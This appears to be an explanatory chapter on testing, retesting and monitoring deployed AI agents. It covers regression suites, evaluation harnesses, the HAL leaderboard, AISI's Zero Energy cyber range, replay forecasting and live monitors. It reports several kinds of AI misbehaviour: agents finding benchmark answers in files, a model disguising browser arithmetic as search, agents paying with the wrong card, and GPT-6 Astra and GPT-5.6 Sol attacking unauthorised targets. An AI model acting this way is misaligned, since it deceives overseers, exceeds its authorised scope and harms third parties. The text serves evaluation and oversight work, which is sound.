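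*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping server bugs that made Claude's answers worse later that year, between August and early September. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put stray characters or broken code into the output, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises it. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The same bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud service, so customers using the same model could get answers of very different quality.

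Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic received the first complaints in early August but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that fixes were in place by 12 September.

Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety tests and a trial on a small group of servers. These checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. The evaluations were also noisy, each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

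Such a fault is hard to find because detecting it takes many runs. Suppose 16% of requests reach a faulty server, where they succeed 70% of the time instead of 90%. The overall success rate falls only from 90% to 86.8%. Detecting that drop would take about 1,600 independent runs before the change and 1,600 after it, and the second batch would have to run during the hours when the fault was at its worst. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and build better tools for investigating complaints.

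The remedies differ because the two companies' tests failed for different reasons. None of OpenAI's existing tests measured the problem behaviour, so running them more often would not have revealed it. Anthropic did test the quality of Claude's answers, but its tests were not sensitive enough and did not run continuously on the servers that customers were using.

### Designing a regression suite

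Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on two sets of tasks, one frozen and one new. The frozen set makes paired comparisons possible. Everything in it has to stay fixed, including the starting database, the grader and any model that plays the customer, since an update to a simulated customer can look like a change in the agent. Teams should also keep the old trajectories, because they may have new questions about the old model after the provider has withdrawn it.

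A frozen test set gradually becomes too easy because developers adjust the prompt until failing tasks pass, and some of these adjustments help only with those tasks. If the agent passes 96% of the frozen set and 84% of comparable new requests, 84% is the better guide to what customers will experience. Running both versions of the agent on the new requests keeps the comparison fair.

Past incidents supply a third group of tests. Huo and colleagues advise companies to give users a way to report failures, to link each report to the agent's trajectory, and to deal first with the most frequent and costly failures. To turn a report into a test, the airline recreates the booking and the conversation, removes personal details, and writes a grader for the specific mistake. The test needs a working copy of the reservation system rather than a replay of recorded tool results, because a new version of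 the agent may make a call that was never recorded.

Incident tests are biased in favor of the new version, because each one is based on a failure by the old version. If a mistake is only occasional, the new version will probably pass a single run even if nobody has fixed it, so each incident test needs repeated runs. The airline should also keep tests of things that have always worked, since an update can break those too.

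The team can check the suite by damaging the agent on purpose. AgentAssay lists ways to do this, such as deleting an instruction, removing a tool, cutting off part of the input or substituting a weaker model. If the airline deletes the 24-hour rule from its agent's instructions and the agent still passes the suite, the suite would probably miss an update that made the model ignore the rule.

Safety results, like success rates, go out of date when an agent is updated. A change of model calls for repeating every test of conduct, because the model makes all the decisions those tests examine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted target in more than half of its runs and its successor never did, so a result from one version can be badly wrong for the next. An update could just as easily make conduct worse. A new tool may justify a smaller retest, but EvoHarnessBench suggests that the retest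 should include some tasks that don't use the tool, since performance on those can get worse too.

### Who has to retest

Some laws require new checks after a large enough change. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the law's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment do not count. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Changes within an authorised plan need no new application. Zhou notes that a significant shift in a regulated product's behaviour may require a new assessment or a report to the regulator, even if someone else's model update caused it. An airline's customer-service agent would normally fall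 outside these rules, so its retesting depends on company policy and contracts.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a much stricter policy for banks and other financial institutions. When a provider releases a new version of the underlying model, the institution suspends every agent that depends on that model until it passes a full set of tests. Nobody can waive this requirement for agents in the two highest risk classes. Changing the system prompt also triggers retesting, which the software enforces by comparing a digital fingerprint of the prompt in use with that of the approved prompt.

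The policy extends to agents that rely on each other's work. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failed its tests, and the system blocked the six others that used its output directly or indirectly. The other ten kept running. The simulation shows that the rule works as designed, but not whether a bank could tolerate stopping that many agents whenever a model changes.

Such a policy also depends on knowing that something has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system regularly queries the provider for the current model version. In August 2025, a bank running this check on Claude Sonnet 4 would have received the same version before and after Anthropic's routing change, so its agents would have stayed in service without a retest.

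## Running evaluations and monitoring deployed agents

Retesting an agent after every update is practical only if a team has already built the infrastructure to run the tests. Anthropic warns that teams without evaluations face weeks of testing whenever a more powerful model comes out.

### From an empty machine to a score

Suppose the airline wants to run each of 200 tasks five times. The evaluation harness first builds a fresh copy of the environment for every run, usually inside a container, an isolated package of software and files that behaves like a separate computer. If two runs shared one reservation database, a cancellation in the first could make the second run's task impossible. The harness also has to set the environment's clock to the same time for every run, or a customer who booked "yesterday evening" will no longer qualify for a refund when someone repeats the test next week.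 Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, names such environments and writing rubrics as the two main engineering bottlenecks in building agent benchmarks.

Next, the harness gives the agent its instructions and tools and sets a limit on tokens, time or money, so an agent stuck in a loop eventually stops. It starts many runs at once, because a thousand two-hour runs would take 83 days on one machine but 20 hours on a hundred. It saves every message, tool call and error, along with the cost and the final state of the environment. Then the graders score the runs, and people check the scores against the logs.

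Much of the work of running an evaluation still needs people, as METR's account of its procedure shows. For an openly available model, METR's staff first have to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since many of METR's tasks are private. They then try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The development tasks are separate from the test set because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks would do better on them than on other work.

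METR then launches six independent runs of each test task, about 1,000 in all. These should take about a day, but machines break, some tasks turn out to need repairs, and METR often has to restart runs. Afterwards it checks whether the agent had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which to rescore. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

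### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) evaluated many models on nine benchmarks using one shared harness. Published scores had been hard to compare. Other teams had tested four or more of the study's models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

The leaderboard, called HAL, covers coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The researchers did 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours.

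On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper model did at least as well as the most expensive one. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, running GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran four models at a lower and a higher setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem in writing before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. They summarise this as higher effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but that is a little too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, at least 21 of the 36 would show equal or lower accuracy about one time in five. Extra reasoning clearly did not help these agents reliably,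 but the results offer little evidence that it generally harmed them. The higher setting also limited Anthropic's models to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, while a run often used hundreds of thousands of tokens in total.

Kapoor and colleagues then used language models to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the official answers in a research paper or in the benchmark's files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. Benchmarks for web agents typically give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details, so accuracy alone does not show which is dangerous.

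The researchers found from the logs that one scaffold, which came with the official τ-bench software, had real test tasks among the worked examples it showed the agent. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

### How the setup changes the result

Problems in the test environment can lower an agent's score. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a CAPTCHA, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles caused only some of these failures, since agents would have failed some of the tasks anyway. But when nobody checks the logs, all of these failures count against the model on the leaderboard.

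A benchmark's instructions can also conflict with the scaffold's. AssistantBench requires a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader marked it wrong.

A benchmark's time limit can make one scaffold look much worse than another. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide for Hugging Face, cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to a Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points when the auditors ran the same OpenAI model in a scaffold other than OpenAI's own. The gap narrowed when agents had more time for each task, so at least part of it came from slowness rather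 than inability.

The guide's example is a small test in which agents analyse measurements of graphene, a form of carbon. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs. In 11 of them it left no results file, and only two failures came from wrong analysis. A developer who saw only the scores might mistakenly focus on improving the model's physics.

Evaluators normally exclude runs cut short by a machine fault. But if the agent caused the crash, for example by filling the disk, the run should count as a failure. Evaluators should set this rule in advance, because it is tempting to look for technical excuses only when a favoured model fails.

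Providers may change a model without announcing it or changing its name. Kapoor and colleagues found that a service that routes requests to several providers may supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

Most of these problems, along with weak elicitation, push scores down. HAL's general-purpose scaffold did worse than a specialised one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Princeton University's *HAL* page now lists CORE-Bench as solved, after the change of scaffold and grading that raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%. So a failed test is weak evidence about what an agent can do, much weaker than a genuine success.

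### Zero Energy

That difference matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute normally leaves a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this network has none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

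Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports counts of 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and they all come from one network. But even a much lower rate would matter to a company that an attacker can target repeatedly. The runs also support OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest risk category for cybersecurity.

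The result does not show how the models would do against an ordinary company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats:

- The network had automated protection but no security staff, so the test could not show whether a defender would have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They still had no passwords, but their position was closer to that of an intruder who already has a foothold.
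- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. That leaves fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
- One of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.
- The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help from the released versions.

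Some of these conditions made the task easier, and the institute can't say by how much. It plans to separate two of these conditions in the next version of the network, which will test agents starting from outside and agents starting with a foothold. But a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could all improve the results, so the institute describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling". Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

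Irregular, an outside company, reached a less alarming result with one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious weaknesses, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because "hardened" covers many defences and the evaluators used different targets and conditions. Someone who had read only Irregular's assessment might still have been surprised by Zero Energy.

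Any environment for testing agents must also contain them, so that nothing they do during a test can affect real systems.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Artificial environments always leave out something that real users do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour. The new model writes a fresh reply in conversations that people had with an earlier model, as in OpenAI's test on its staff's coding tasks. A model then grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the measured rates serve as forecasts. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic to see how close the forecasts were.

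Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the 13 cases where the researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the replay was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven.

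The replay did less well against a very simple baseline, the assumption that rates of misbehaviour will not change. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave a better forecast for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no more accurate on average. Many rates had hardly moved since the previous model, which favours the baseline. The replay is therefore most useful when rates do change, though nobody knows beforehand which releases will change them.

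The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the test software and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

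The airline could use the same check. If its current agent fails on 5% of real requests but only 1% of replayed ones, the replay is too easy, and a good replay result for the next version is weak evidence that it will handle real requests well.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and services that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore simulates the tool results. At first, a model comparing real and simulated coding runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

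Replaying old conversations with a new model can still miss rare disasters, as any sample can. It also rarely tests abilities that only the new model has, because users had no reason to ask the old model for them.

### Releasing in stages and watching what happens

Companies can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by giving a new version of an agent to a few users first. Suppose the airline handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them, or 500, to a new version whose success rate is 85%, down from 90%. If the airline can tell which requests succeeded, it has an 80% chance of detecting the drop after about 415 requests to the new version, so it would probably find out within a day.

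Customers do not report every failure, however. A customer who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify for a refund may believe it. If customers report one failure in ten, complaints rise from 1% of requests to 1.5%, and the airline needs about 4,800 requests, or almost ten days of the trial, to detect the increase. By then the new version will have failed about 720 people. Staff could find problems sooner by reading a random sample of conversations, if the privacy rules allow it.

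Access can also depend on who the user is. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists and continues to monitor their use.

A live monitor checks what an agent does as it works. It may be ordinary code, such as a rule that holds every refund above $1,000, or a language model that reads the trajectory. A monitor that checks each action before it runs can prevent harm but slows the agent down. One that reads the record afterwards doesn't slow it down, but can't undo harm such as the deletion of a database.

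False alarms limit what either kind can do. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of those runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless runs, so staff would have to read more than a hundred records to find each real case. Companies can have a second, more careful model sort the alarms first, but any real cases it dismisses add to those the monitor missed.

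Privacy restricts both monitoring and replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, requests from other companies' software and anything with an attached file. Much of the work people give to agents falls into those groups, so OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts are least informative about the users who may depend most on agents.

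Agents that work only inside an AI company have no customers to complain and no public version for outsiders to test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring all trajectories, including the model's written reasoning, and requiring an alignment evaluation before staff could use the model. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether the model has passed while also wanting to use it.

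### From an incident to a new test

Once an incident has shown that a failure is possible, evaluators can build a test for it. For example, AISI, the UK institute, ran a simulated cybersecurity exercise for GPT-6 Astra after several incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). To see what the model would attempt, the institute switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks.

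GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's test with a planted target had shown the opposite. Anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that this behaviour had disappeared in the newer model.

Rebuilding the general situation is more useful than copying the incident exactly, because a developer can easily train a model not to repeat one known mistake. Running the new test on older models also helps. If they fail just as often, the problem is not new and earlier tests missed it. Calculator hacking went through a similar process after it first appeared with GPT-5.1. A later reanalysis showed that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release, and by GPT-5.4 it was one of the behaviours that OpenAI forecast.

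### Who can run these tests

Running a test often costs less than building it. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in model use. But the network took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute needed help from a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models solved the test the first time the institute used it.

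The cost of running an evaluation can still stop a university from testing a model. HAL's researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else. Princeton has since paused adding new models to the HAL leaderboard. METR also skips some releases for lack of capacity, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

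Even well-funded evaluators depend on developers for access. The UK institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its safeguards only because OpenAI provided that version. Records of real use are even harder to get. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about advanced models often depends on data that only their developers have.

Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication, as a substitute for private data. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing. However, the conversations are old and come from a chatbot, so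 they are a poor guide to agents that spend hours using tools.

Hugging Face's guide proposes sharing more of the work. Ghosh argues that evaluators should publish their methods, code and data where they can, so that others can find mistakes, compare results and keep the tests up to date. A new team could then start from existing tasks and environments and spend its effort on expert knowledge and checking. The graphene test's makers, for example, rebuilt it from a public task and found that a crude script got the expected final answer on all eight problems without doing the required analysis. They added a check of the intermediate values and published the records of their runs.

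Shared infrastructure can also make it easier to start running evaluations. An agent benchmark usually requires a powerful computer, accounts with several services and a machine that stays on for a day. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes testing six open models on an engineering benchmark entirely on Hugging Face's computers.

Publishing everything would spoil many tests. HAL's agents, for example, found a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face. The guide therefore treats tasks, environments, graders, run records and results separately when deciding what to publish and what to protect. Rogge's engineering benchmark was private, but the code that ran it is public.
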